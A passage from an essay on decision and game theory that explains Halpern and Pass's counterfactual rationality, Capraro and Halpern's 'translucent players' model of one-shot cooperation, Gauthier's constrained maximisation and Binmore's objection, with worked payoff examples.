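Halpern and Pass then ask which strategies are consistent with "common counterfactual belief of rationality". Under this condition, every player is rational, each player believes that the others would remain rational even if she switched strategies, each believes that the others would still believe this of one another, and so on. A player need not believe that she herself would still be rational after switching, since the switch may be foolish.

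The strategies consistent with this condition are those that survive repeated deletion of "minimax dominated" strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some alternative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survives because it can yield as much as 2 and defecting can yield as little as 1. Defection also survives, because it can yield as much as 3 and cooperating can yield as little as 0.

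The condition therefore permits either move, and a player can't use it to choose between them until she has definite beliefs about detection. If the players also know each other's strategies, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy the condition, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting.

Program equilibrium also allows both of these outcomes, but the two theories differ when a threat would hurt the player who carries it out. Halpern and Pass give an example in which two players each announce a whole number, here from 1 to 3. Both receive the lower number, and a player who announced the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Two programs can sustain announcements of 2 by threatening to announce 1 against any program with different text, which would leave a deviator with at most 1.5. But announcing 1 always earns 1, while any other number earns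 at least 1.5, so a rational player would not carry out the threat. Once 1 is ruled out, announcing 3 earns at least 2.5 and announcing 2 earns only 2. Under common counterfactual belief of rationality, both players must therefore announce 3.

### Do people expect to be noticed?

Many people cooperate in one-shot experiments with anonymous strangers, even when they play over computers and opponents can't see their faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others often notice a change of plan. They cite findings that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of watching eyes make people litter less and give more in some games. This evidence is indirect, and Capraro and Halpern say that experiments still need to establish whether players believe they are translucent and how likely they think detection is.

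Their model reproduces six regularities that other researchers had found in four games.

| Game | Rules | How cooperation varies |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A player can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. | It rises with the benefit and falls with the cost. |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Two travelers claim compensation for identical lost value. Both get the lower claim, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus an equal penalty for the other. | It falls as the bonus and penalty grow. |
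| Public Goods game | Each player can put up to $1 into a pool. Each dollar in the pool pays every player a fixed return of less than $1. | It rises with the return and with the number of players. |
| Bertrand competition | Firms choose prices between a floor and a ceiling. The cheapest makes the sale, and ties share it. | It falls with the number of firms and with the price floor. |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player in the model cooperates if pd exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. In the Public Goods game with N players and a return of ρ per dollar, she contributes if pdρ(N − 1) exceeds 1 − ρ. The left side is her expected loss from others noticing that she kept a dollar and withholding their own, and the right side is the net cost to her of contributing it.

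Suppose she puts p at 0.7 and d at 0.2. If the return is 50 cents per dollar, she contributes in groups of nine or more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she cooperates only if the benefit is more than about seven times the cost. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the benefit is twice the cost, so she would defect. One experiment that Capraro and Halpern cite found close to 80% cooperation when the benefit was ten times the cost.

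These predictions concern whether cooperation rises or falls, not its level. To derive them, Capraro and Halpern assume that every range of values of p and d occurs somewhere in the population. They don't measure either value, so many different levels of cooperation would fit. They also assume that players expect others to cooperate fully or not at all, although many people in Public Goods experiments contribute half.

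Another finding fits the model better. Shafir and Tversky found that about 90% of people defected in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. A player who has already chosen cannot respond to a change of plan, so translucency gives no reason to cooperate with them. But the model then predicts that everyone who knows the choice will defect, so explaining the roughly 10% who cooperated requires another assumption.

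### Other explanations of the same behaviour

Capraro and Halpern compare their model with several others, and most fail to predict at least one of the regularities. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, in which people dislike unequal payoffs, makes no clear prediction about group size in the Public Goods game. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but less often when they would lose more, can't predict more than 50% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting always has a higher payoff. Iterated regret minimization predicts no cooperation in that game.

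Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels have a different model of inequality aversion that can fit each game separately, but Capraro and Halpern found no single version that fits all four. The model also predicts that people would rather burn a dollar than give it to a stranger, to keep payoffs equal. In an experiment, over 90% preferred to give it away.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model does predict all six regularities. It assumes that people care about their own payoff, the total payoff and the payoff of whoever is worst off. Such a player may cooperate because she values what the other player gets, even if she is certain that nobody would notice a defection. The six regularities therefore don't show that people reason about how an opponent would respond.

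To separate translucency from the Charness–Rabin model, Capraro and Halpern point to a choice between gaining an amount at a stranger's expense and losing the same amount to the stranger. The total and the lowest payoff are the same either way, so a Charness–Rabin player never strictly prefers to lose the money, but about one person in six does. Translucency can explain their choice only if they believe that their social group may be watching and would approve. In the 2019 version of *Translucent players*, Capraro and Halpern extend the idea to people who think God may be watching.

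This extension changes what a player wants, so it no longer relies only on an opponent's response to a defection. The evidence for the extension therefore doesn't support the original detection model. Capraro and Halpern expect that several factors contribute to cooperation.

### Reading an opponent's disposition

David Gauthier had already used the idea of translucency in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares a straightforward maximiser, who always makes the move with the highest payoff, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with anyone he expects to share this disposition and defects against everyone else. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it gives the highest payoff one can practically get from others who have it.

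If everyone's disposition is fully visible, constrained maximisers get 2 from each other and 1 from straightforward maximisers, while straightforward maximisers get 1 from everyone. Sobel describes how Gauthier contrasts this argument for constrained maximisation with a rival argument for straightforward maximisation, which is that exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating if the other player's behaviour is held fixed. Gauthier rejects the rival argument because the other player's behaviour depends on the disposition he sees.

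People are harder to read than this, so Gauthier also considers imperfect recognition. Let m be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognize each other and cooperate, and let e be the probability that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. All other meetings end in mutual defection. If a fraction k of the population is constrained, the average payoffs are:

- 1 + km − (1 − k)e for a constrained maximiser
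- 1 + 2ke for a straightforward maximiser

The constrained disposition is better when m/e is greater than 1 + 1/k. If half the population is constrained, recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a fifth is constrained, recognition must be more than six times as likely. Constrained maximisers who are heavily outnumbered must therefore be very good at telling each other from straightforward maximisers.

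Parfit (2001) points out that it would be better still to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to break promises. Gauthier replied that we are too translucent to keep up the deception. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may work only for a single newcomer to a population of simple rule-followers. In the formulas above, k stays fixed while one player chooses a disposition, but if everyone else is choosing too, a player can't take their dispositions as given.

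Gauthier also holds that an act is rational if it follows from a disposition that was rational to acquire. MacAskill rejects this claim when he distinguishes the right act from the right sort of agent to be.

### Binmore's objection

Ken Binmore rejects a shorter argument for cooperation, which he calls the fallacy of the twins. According to this argument, two equally rational players face the same problem and must reach the same answer, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Since mutual cooperation gives each a higher payoff, each should cooperate.

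Binmore accepts that two rational players will make the same choice. But a player still working out which choice is rational must also consider moves that a rational player would not make. If she imagines making such a move, she has no reason to suppose that a rational opponent would make it too. She should therefore compare her moves while holding his fixed, and defecting gives her the higher payoff. Binmore also argues against Gauthier that people can't easily bind themselves to a disposition, and that others can't detect it reliably enough.

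The first objection doesn't apply to the leaking firms. Neither infers its rival's choice from its own, because the rival learns about a change of plan through the leak and then has an ordinary reason to respond. Halpern and Pass also agree with Binmore that a player may suppose herself irrational while her opponents remain rational. But the objection applies to what Shafir and Tversky call quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their own reasoning influenced someone else's while knowing that it doesn't. Capraro and Halpern suggest that their model can also be read as a formal account of such thinking. The same value of d can therefore describe players who sensibly fear being noticed or players who are making this mistake.

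Exact copies of a program are a harder case for Binmore. Their moves match because their code is the same, and would match even if the moves were irrational. If a player supposes that she makes an irrational move, she can't assume that a rational opponent who isn't a copy would make it too, but she has a better reason to assume that a copy would.

### Where the detection probability comes from

A firm that plans to cooperate could still sue, so supposing that it sues contradicts no theorem. The closest-state function therefore needs only possible states, and the problem of counterpossibles doesn't arise. But when a deterministic program outputs C, supposing that it defects requires the function to return either an impossible state or a state in which a different program has replaced it.

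The approach also takes the opponent's response as given. Capraro and Halpern say that the source of a player's beliefs about p and d doesn't matter for their purposes. Halpern and Pass considered deriving the response by treating leaks as moves in a larger game. The players would then react to leaks, to leaked reactions, and so on without limit. It would also be unclear what "intending" to cooperate means for a player who may revise her plan at any point. The theorist would still have to specify how likely each leak is.

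Players may not learn from experience that their value of d is wrong. In a 2014 version of their paper, Capraro and Halpern define a "translucent equilibrium", in which players are rational and have correct beliefs about the strategies that others actually use. Their beliefs about how others would respond to a switch can still be wrong. Two players who each put d at 0.6 can therefore cooperate forever even if neither would notice a defection. Like the agent that never takes the $10, they never see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

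When an opponent's code is available, a player can sometimes calculate d instead of guessing it. For example, d is 0 for CooperateBot and 1 − ε for the grounded FairBot, where ε is the probability that FairBot takes its random step. If the opponent is an exact copy of the player, the code alone doesn't settle the value, because d is 0 under CDT and 1 under FDT.
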